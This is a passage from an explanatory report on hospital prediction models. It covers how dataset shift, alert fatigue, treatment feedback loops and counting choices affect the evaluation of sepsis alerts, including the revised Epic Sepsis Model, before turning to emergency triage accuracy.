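Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The increase was 410 alerts a day, or about 17 per hospital. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is nearly three extra hours of work a day in an average hospital. By the fifth week, alerts were 58% above the starting figure. The counts cover patients who scored high under a uniform rule, so nurses in a hospital with a different threshold or paging policy may have received more or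 fewer alerts.

The share of flagged patients rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Patients who come in for these are mostly in fair health and seldom trigger a sepsis alert. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% and left the number of alerts at 953. The additional 410 alerts must have come from patients who scored higher than those the hospitals had treated before.

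Those patients may really have been in more danger. Wong and colleagues cite research in which more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The model may instead have become worse at recognising sepsis, or both may have happened. The researchers did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their data can't separate these explanations.

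It is unclear what a correct alert would have been. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. A nurse could have received an alert for a gravely ill patient and had no use for the steps it was meant to start.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a change in patients, practice or records that makes a model's training data a poor guide. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) present Michigan's pause as an extreme example. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, who co-wrote this letter, also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, published four months later, which says only that dataset shift "could have" caused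 the increase. Neither publication gives accuracy figures for those weeks, so the more cautious wording is better supported.

Three distinct changes can happen at once. Let X be the information in a patient's record and Y be whether the patient has sepsis.

The mix of patients can change so that some kinds of record become more common, while patients with the same record have the same risk as before (P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not). Cancelling planned operations has roughly this effect. A well-calibrated model would still estimate each remaining patient's risk correctly, but a larger share of them would cross the alert threshold.

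Sepsis can become more or less common while patients with and without it look the same as before (P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not). Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but positive predictive value changes and the risk estimates become wrong. If the odds of sepsis double throughout the hospital, a patient whose estimated risk is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) has actual odds of 2 to 9, or a risk of about 18%.

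Finally, the same record can come to mean something different, a change in P(Y|X) that a new rate of illness doesn't explain. Before 2020, a high fever and fast breathing in an inpatient were reasonable evidence of a bacterial infection. During the first wave, many patients had both because of the virus. Changes in record-keeping can also alter what a record means, even if the patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues cite routine software updates that change how a variable is defined, and new sets of standard orders, which matter a good deal to a model that uses doctors' orders as inputs. They also note that when American payers began to reimburse sepsis differently from other causes of death, hospitals documented more of it.

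How much of this could a hospital detect by counting alerts? Consider an invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, before and after three different changes:

| | Before | Sepsis becomes three times as common | Fever becomes a weaker sign of sepsis | Septic patients' signs stop reaching the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
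| False alarms | 95 | 85 | 145 | 115 |
| All alerts | 125 | 175 | 175 | 125 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 51% | 17% | 8% |
| Misses | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Alerts rise by 40% when sepsis becomes more common, and each alert is then twice as reliable. They rise by the same amount when fever becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, but the alerts are then less reliable. A change in the mix of patients could also produce the same total. When septic patients' signs stop being recorded, the model misses twice as many patients while the alert count stays the same. Counting alerts can therefore reveal a change only if it affects the total, and staff have to examine patients to find out what changed.

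Charting the share of patients flagged each week is still worthwhile because it can reveal a problem quickly. Across the 24 hospitals, that share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in every week up to the first COVID-19 case. It reached 10.6% one week later and 15% the week after that. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so a chart might have given a warning at least a week sooner, though figures from one hospital fluctuate more than those from 24. The raw number of alerts was slower to show the problem. It had fallen slightly one week after the first case because the wards were emptying.

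Slow shifts are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. That is a net increase of six alerts per 100 patients over most of a decade, which week-to-week comparisons would not detect.

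A model can also fail by not raising an alert. BEACON is a model in hospital use that predicts failure of the circulation and of breathing. *A global log for medical AI* (2025, since updated) reports, from logs of its use, that its scores depended partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. A patient's score could fall because nobody had tested her recently, and a doctor might take the lower number as a sign of recovery. The developers had anticipated the effect but had not detected it in offline tests, and it was substantially larger in use. Researchers also used the logs to compare BEACON's accuracy in men and women every 18 days. They used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations over time and signals a warning when the total crosses a limit. The total briefly crossed the limit in early February 2026. Such a chart needs outcomes as well as scores, and an 18-day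 period may contain few cases of organ failure, so a brief spike could be chance.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Singh acknowledges that the 24-hospital study did not measure alert fatigue. Few studies measure it directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a stand-in.

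The number of alerts per nurse per shift measures exposure to alerts but not how nurses respond. Response time is more relevant, but only two of the 22 reviews reported it. Ten reported the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss or don't act on, and only three reported whether those overrides were appropriate.

Override rates are often very high. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. It also cites a large academic health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is too little time to reconsider a patient's care.

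Nurses say that too many alarms make them less attentive. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. These findings make fatigue plausible, but they don't show how quickly attention falls as alerts increase.

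Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested that relationship in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received about 1.27 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, plus 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They wanted to distinguish cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones, from desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

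The results favoured overload over desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following months, as it would have if clinicians had become desensitised.

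If the 30% drop were causal, going from two reminders per visit to three would slightly increase the total number accepted. Going from three to four would reduce the total by about 7%, because acceptances of the other three would fall by more than the fourth added. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

The effect may not be so simple. The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a general overload. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which responses to a trial-recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship between the volume of alerts and the share overridden. The figures may also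 not apply to sepsis, because a vaccination reminder can wait until the next visit.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Even perfectly attentive staff would override most alerts if most alerts were false. In the first section's invented hospital, a nurse who checked every patient flagged under Setting A and judged each one correctly would dismiss 84% of the alerts.

Staff may also have good reason to take no new action on a correct alert. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* describes a maternity unit where nurses had to choose a response to each alert. They left fewer than 1% of 2,643 alerts unacknowledged, and in 52% of cases they answered that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. Counting only alerts that led to a new call to the doctor would have given a response rate of 28%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis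 predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had occurred.

Distrust of alerts is a different problem from fatigue. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts in the hospital's record system were not effective, so staff didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved". Muting repeated alerts might help overloaded staff, but it would do little for those who have concluded the alerts are useless. Wong and colleagues, in their 2026 test of the revised Epic model, calculated that silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

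To identify alert fatigue, a hospital has to know which dismissed alerts deserved a response. Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. If positive predictive value fell during the first COVID-19 wave, nurses who started to give alerts less weight may have been judging them correctly. But if they also became slower to respond to patients who had bacterial sepsis, that would be evidence of fatigue. The proposed measure requires reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts patient by patient, and nobody has yet validated it.

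### How treatment distorts the accuracy figures

Hospital records of who developed sepsis can't always show whether an alert was correct. An alert is meant to get the patient treated, and if the treatment prevents sepsis, the records show an alert followed by no sepsis, just as they would after a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a model with this problem a "victim of its own success".

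Take Setting A again and suppose that the serious illness is sepsis. Of 10,000 patients, 300 would develop it without the model. The model flags 180 of them in time, along with 970 others, and misses 120. The records then depend on how often staff manage to prevent sepsis in the 180:

| | None prevented | Half prevented | Nine in ten prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded correct alerts | 180 | 90 | 18 |
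| Recorded false alarms | 970 | 1,060 | 1,132 |
| Misses | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 16% | 8% | 2% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, but its figures are worst in the column where it has helped the most patients. A manager who saw 13% and 2% would probably switch the model off.

Retraining the model on these records could make things worse. If staff prevent half the cases, only 8% of flagged patients develop sepsis, compared with 16% without the alerts. The retrained model would therefore rate such patients as fairly low risk. With an alert threshold of 10%, it might stop flagging them, and their sepsis rate would return to 16%.

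Alerts can also distort the figures in the opposite direction, because researchers who apply the Sepsis-3 definition treat orders for a blood culture and antibiotics as signs of a suspected infection. Suppose one in ten of the 970 patients with false alarms has a failing organ for a reason other than infection, such as dehydration. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for these 97 patients as a precaution, the patients will meet the research definition of sepsis, and the hospital will record 97 false alarms as correct alerts.

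Combining this with the column in which staff prevent half the cases gives 187 recorded correct alerts, a sensitivity of 61% and a positive predictive value of 16%. These figures nearly match the true ones only because two large errors cancel out. If doctors ordered fewer cultures, the recorded accuracy would drop even if the model stayed the same.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which an outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. Hospitals differ in whom they test, which can partly explain why a model appears to perform differently from one hospital to another.

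### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest solution is to keep calculating scores for everyone but withhold them from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients. Nobody acts on those scores, so they can be compared fairly with the patients' outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from patients treated without its help.

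If the invented hospital withheld scores from 5% of its patients, or 500 people, about 15 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag nine of them without clinicians seeing the alerts. If prompt treatment prevents half of such cases, alerts could have prevented sepsis in four or five of those nine patients. The hospital's estimate of the model's sensitivity would still be very rough, since nine out of 15 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 36% to 80%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) makes the general point that relying only on an untreated control group removes the bias but can leave results too uncertain to be conclusive.

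A temporary pause in alerts gives the same kind of clean data for a whole hospital, if the software keeps recording scores. Michigan's pause could have provided such data, although accuracy in the first weeks of a pandemic would have been a poor guide to accuracy in normal times. Hospitals can also run a model in silent mode, hidden from staff, before they introduce it. *P-WIN deployment* describes doing this in a children's intensive care unit, where the model made predictions every 30 minutes. Silent mode avoids the feedback at the start but can't show what happens to accuracy after the alerts go live.

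Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or go without one. Such trials directly measure the benefit to patients, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed.

Other researchers try to correct the figures without withholding anything. The simplest method is to assess the model only on patients who received no treatment, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe. But doctors leave patients untreated largely because they seem well, so this group is not typical. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead estimate how many cases the model has prevented and add them back. Let E be the change in the rate of sepsis that the model causes,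 which is negative if it prevents cases. Then

corrected positive predictive value = recorded positive predictive value − E / (share of patients flagged)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − (missed cases / all patients) / (recorded rate of sepsis − E)

When staff prevent 90 cases among 10,000 patients, E is −0.9 percentage points. The corrected positive predictive value is the recorded 7.8% plus 0.9/11.5, or 15.7%. Adding the 0.9 points to the recorded sepsis rate of 2.1% gives 3.0%, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 1.2/3.0, or 60%. Both corrected figures match the true values.

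E is hard to find because nobody can see which cases the alerts prevented. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how much treatment lowers a patient's risk and how much more often staff treat patients once the model is in use. If treatment lowers risk by 50 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 3.0% to 4.8%, E is −0.5 × 1.8, or −0.9 points. In their simulations, when treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the uncorrected sensitivity and positive predictive value were off by about 40% and 65% of their true values, respectively. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

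Real hospitals don't know the effect of treatment so exactly. To estimate it from records, researchers must assume they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and they can't test that assumption. The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that staff see only the alerts. The Epic model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay, so these formulas would not apply to it without further work.

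The rate of sepsis among unflagged patients, here 120 of 8,850, or 1.4%, avoids most of these problems. Treating flagged patients does not change what happens to unflagged ones, so the 120 misses are the same in every column of the table. Ansari and colleagues show that the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the condition needs no correction, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. A hospital can therefore track the sepsis rate in this group, though it would also rise if sepsis became more common, so it needs the same careful reading as the alert count. The rate would be misleading if nurses took the lack of an alert as reassurance and checked those patients less often, or if doctors ordered fewer cultures for them and some of their sepsis went unrecorded.

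## The revised Epic Sepsis Model across health systems

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Outside researchers have found it clearly better than the original, but their AUROCs for it range from 0.62 to 0.92, partly because some counted patients and others counted individual scores.

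### What Epic changed

The first version used fixed weights, so a fast heart rate counted the same whatever else was in the record. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110 and then whether the blood pressure is low. A fast heart rate can therefore count for more in a patient with low blood pressure. Training builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs.

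Epic also replaced its billing-code definition of sepsis with the Sepsis-3 definition. It reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which had made the first version's scores partly reflect whether doctors already suspected sepsis, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among the new inputs, so the model still uses some information about treatment. Sepsis-3 also depends on cultures and antibiotics, so the model still learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians suspected.

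The third change was local tuning, or adjusting the model to a hospital's own past patients before using it. At the Boston health system Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model's structure and inputs. Dutta and colleagues matched those inputs to local records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. Each hospital that tunes the model gets a somewhat different version, so test results from one hospital are only a rough guide to how well the model will work at another.

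The leak seems to have shrunk. In their 2026 test, Wong and colleagues discarded every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas the original model's AUROC had fallen to chance level in a similar analysis at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they cut off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they cut them off at the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly.

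### Better than the original at every site

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model locally. Staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold at the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

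| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7 to 14%. Epic's own tests gave the new version an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results roughly agreed with the company's. The new version still raises many false alarms. At Michigan, the published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 44 patients a day and correctly flagged about seven.

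Staff were acting on the alerts, which may have distorted these figures by preventing some sepsis and by prompting the orders used to define it. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

The mix of patients explains some of the variation between sites. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at hospital than sepsis that begins on the ward. At the two sites with the highest AUROCs, more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Those sites also had many very short visits, and people who soon go home are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.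 Over two thirds of all visits were by people sent home from the emergency department, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis.

The table's last row concerns septic patients who are missing from the other results. The model's scores are erratic in the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. If those patients counted as misses, sensitivity would be 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

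There is a case for leaving them out, because someone who already has sepsis on arrival needs a good triage nurse more than a forecast. But a hospital that quotes the 60% should make clear that the figure excludes some of its septic patients, and that figure will exclude more of them at a hospital with a slow laboratory.

### Why one national alert threshold would fail

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its septic patients, while Emory caught 60% at a threshold of 37. If every hospital used 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60%, possibly far fewer. Using 14 everywhere would let Emory catch more than 60%, but its staff would also have to respond to alerts for every patient scoring between 14 and 37. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluation, which is too high for Michigan to reach 60% and lower than the thresholds at which the other three sites reached it.

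The score is also not a percentage risk. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Local tuning probably adds to the problem, because hospitals with different patients and test-ordering habits have each trained their own version.

One threshold can also work badly within a single health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle and colleagues, tested the model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston with a threshold of 25. Among patients over 69, the model flagged 67% of those who developed sepsis and 32% of those who did not. Among patients under 34, it flagged 35% of those who developed sepsis and less than 1% of those who did not. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so the model's sensitivity in that group is uncertain, but the difference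 in false alarm rates is too large to be due to chance.

The best threshold also depends on how many patients staff have time to check. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated shifts at NewYork-Presbyterian in which one physician assistant covers 200 patients. They assumed a patient has a 10% chance of prompting a check without an alert and 60% with one. Flagging the 40 highest-scoring patients then creates about 40 requests for checks, 20 of which would have come anyway.

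If the assistant has time for only 20 checks and takes requests as they come, half go unanswered, including some for the sickest patients. By the researchers' formula, it would be better to flag only 16 patients in that case, and 80 if the assistant had time for 60 checks. In the simulations, fixed thresholds found up to 40% fewer septic patients in time than a threshold suited to the staffing. The researchers based the assumed request rates on a consultation with a clinician at the hospital, so the 40% figure illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

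Chan and colleagues also compared Epic's model with one they had trained themselves. Epic's model had the higher AUROC (0.826 against 0.806), but when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, their own model found up to 23% more septic patients. It was better at ranking the few patients at the top of the list, who were the only ones the assistant had time to check.

### One patient, 192 scores

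Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. A hypothetical woman admitted at noon on Monday who meets the criteria for sepsis at noon on Wednesday has 192 scores by then. Her score is above the threshold of 25 from three to four o'clock on Wednesday morning, which gives four high scores. It then drops, rises above 25 again at nine and stays there until noon, which adds 12 more.

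A researcher who counts her once per stay records one success, because the model flagged her before she became septic. A researcher who counts every prediction has to choose a time horizon, the period within which sepsis must follow for a high score to be correct:

| Way of counting | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
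| Per prediction, sepsis within 8 hours | 12 | 4 | 20 | 156 |
| Per prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 16 | 0 | 32 | 144 |

For this patient, the model's sensitivity is 100% when measured per stay, 38% with the eight-hour horizon and 33% with the 12-hour horizon. The researcher's choice of horizon determines whether the scores from three o'clock count as false alarms or correct alerts.

Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, reviewed 48 tests of early-warning scores and found that most (34) counted patient stays, 12 counted sets of observations and two did both. They mention one model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 for predicting death in hospital and another with 0.89 to 0.90. The first model was run once, at the start of each admission, and the second was run on every set of vital signs, so the difference in AUROC is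 weak evidence of which model is better.

The choice has a large effect on the number needed to evaluate. These are the results from Wong and colleagues, at the same thresholds as before. The first row follows from the positive predictive values:

| Number needed to evaluate | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged per septic patient found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
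| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The per-patient figures suit a hospital that wants to put people on a watch list for the rest of their stay. A nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to respond to an alert needs to know how likely sepsis is to develop soon, which is closer to what the lower rows measure.

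Wong and colleagues interpret the 12-hour figures as 21 to 35 alerts to manage or silence for each case of sepsis. The figures are actually the number of high scores for each correct high score, and one septic patient can have many correct high scores. The woman in the example had 16 high scores, 12 of them correct within eight hours, which gives a number needed to evaluate of 1.3, even though all 16 came from one patient. A nurse would receive fewer pages than there are high scores, since software would normally send one page for a run of them.

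### The same Tufts data, counted twice

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode and was the version Epic supplies, without local tuning.

| Tufts, threshold of 25 | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
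| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

In the per-patient analysis, the researchers used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. In the per-prediction analysis, every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight.

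Tuttle and colleagues argue that the result per patient is biased upward. The researcher must know when sepsis began to choose which of a septic patient's scores to use, and nobody on the ward knows this at the time. The method also discards any false alarms that septic patients had before the final eight hours. Patients without sepsis tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to flag them wrongly. At Tufts their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Sensitivity and specificity therefore cover different periods, and they conclude that an AUROC built from both does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

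The first two points are convincing. The third is less clear-cut, because a quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed more than 30 hours. Taking the highest score from such a long stay gives the model more chances to be wrong than an eight-hour window would, which lowers the AUROC.

Wong and colleagues used a more generous rule for septic patients, counting any high score before onset as a correct alert. At MetroHealth, a quarter of these alerts came more than 27 hours before onset. Some of those patients may have been developing sepsis slowly, but others may have been ill with something else at the time.

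Counting by prediction also has faults. It treats the woman's 20 low scores between four and nine o'clock on Wednesday morning as misses, although an alert at nine still gave three hours' warning. Patients who stay longer also count for more because they have more predictions. The median patient had 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* notes that this way of calculating AUROC assumes a patient's repeated scores are independent, though two scores taken 15 minutes apart usually use nearly the same information.

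The change of unit also can't fully explain why the AUROC fell by 0.24 at Tufts. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues used the same eight-hour horizon, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84. In the other four health systems, it fell by 0.04 to 0.07 with a 12-hour horizon.

Lack of local tuning may be part of the reason, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would improve their results. But the untuned model's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was within the range of the tuned ones, so it was not obviously a poor model. Another likely reason is that they calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long. Pooling all the hours would also compare new arrivals with patients on their third day. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were most common in the first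 two hours. Because the model gave new arrivals higher scores, pooling would probably have raised the AUROC.

Some researchers combine the two units. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) describes two measures: the share of events that at least one alarm preceded, and the share of alarms that an event followed within the horizon. Under these measures, the woman's one event would count as detected, and 12 of her 16 high scores would count as correct. This avoids recording 20 misses for a patient the model identified, while still counting her false alarms. Researchers still have to choose the horizon.

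### When muting hides the alert that matters

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires, to limit alert fatigue. Suppose the woman's nurse answers the alert at 3 a.m. and finds her stable, and the software then mutes further alerts for eight hours. Her score crosses the threshold again at 9 a.m., but no alert sounds until 11 a.m., which gives staff one hour's warning instead of three.

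Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting and found that the average AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms earlier in their stay, and that these alarms mute the software shortly before sepsis develops. If so, muting does the most harm to patients who are about to develop sepsis.

Part of the fall may come from how hours are counted. If an alert goes off at nine and staff respond, they do not need another at ten. An analysis that treats a muted hour as an hour without an alert would still record a miss at ten. A better test of muting would count the septic patients who lost their only useful warning and measure how many hours of warning the others lost.

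Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts, because the same eight-hour rule greatly reduced alerts in their simulation. Both findings can be true, since a rule can remove many useless alerts along with a few that mattered. Their four health systems used tuned models, while the 0.53 comes from an untuned one. A tuned model that raised fewer early false alarms would be muted less often, so the rule might do less damage.

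The silence need not last eight hours. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) describes an intensive care alarm that stays quiet for 30 minutes after each alert and resets sooner if the patient's circulation fails and then recovers. A nurse on a general ward, who has more patients and sees each one less often, would struggle to work with alerts that repeated every half hour. A ward could instead keep the long silence but allow a new alert if the score rises sharply again.

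## AI advice for triage nurses in emergency departments

Triage nurses in emergency departments have only a few minutes with each new patient to decide how long that person can safely wait. Some hospitals now give them software that suggests an answer. Unlike early-warning models, which score patients who already have a bed and a nurse, this software assesses new arrivals. To know whether its suggestions help, a hospital needs to know how often nurses undertriage patients without them, which is hard to measure.

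### How a nurse assigns a level

Emergency doctors developed the Emergency Severity Index in the 1990s, and more than 70% of American emergency departments use it. The nurse assigns level 1 to patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube, and level 2 to other patients who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the patient will need, and assigns level 5 for none, level 4 for one, and level 3 for two or more. Before settling on level 3, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs and considers level 2 if they are dangerous.

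Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders. An X-ray, a CT scan and intravenous fluids each count as one, while tablets, splints and tetanus injections don't count. A man who needs only an X-ray of his ankle is therefore level 4, and a woman with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3. The nurse assigns the feverish, confused 70-year-old from the first section to level 2 without counting resources.

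Vital signs are the only objective data in the Emergency Severity Index, according to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023). Levels 3 to 5 measure expected workload more than danger. Nurses rarely use levels 1 and 5. A study of more than five million visits found 98% of patients in levels 2 to 4. Its lead author, the emergency doctor Dana Sax, says in Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* that a five-level system "may not really be that useful".

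### Counting undertriage from what happened later

Most earlier studies of triage accuracy relied on experts to review records or judge invented cases, usually in small numbers. For *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) instead wrote rules that a computer could apply to every record. They used 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020.

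Five doctors and three nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were. A level 1 intervention is a life-saving one within an hour of arrival, such as mechanical ventilation, a transfusion or admission to intensive care. Death in the emergency department also counts. Level 2 covers the same events after the first hour, along with certain urgent drugs. The team then compared each patient's assigned level with the care that followed:

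| Assigned level | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two resources and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | A level 1 intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A level 1 or 2 intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, any listed intervention or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any listed intervention or admission | (not possible) |

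By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The 3.3% is a share of all visits, not of critically ill patients.

Among patients who needed a level 1 or 2 intervention, nurses had placed only 65.9% in level 1 or 2. The other 34.1% were in the slower queues. Together with the reported specificity of 83.4% and the number of patients at each level, this gives approximately the following table:

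| | Needed a level 1 or 2 intervention | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in level 1 or 2 | 108,000 | 855,000 | 963,000 |
| Placed in level 3, 4 or 5 | 56,000 | 4,296,000 | 4,352,000 |
| Total | 164,000 | 5,151,000 | 5,315,000 |

The 56,000 missed patients made up about 1% of all visits but a third of the high-acuity patients. Some had strokes and needed clot-dissolving drugs, but nurses had placed them in level 4. Most of the other undertriaged visits were probably less serious, such as those of level 4 patients who turned out to need two resources.

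In the study, nurses undertriaged 60.9% of the patients who had a level 1 intervention. This figure overstates the danger, because most of those undertriaged were in level 2, where doctors see patients within minutes. The 4,014 patients in levels 3 to 5, or 14.1% of this group, are more worrying.

### What trauma care tolerates

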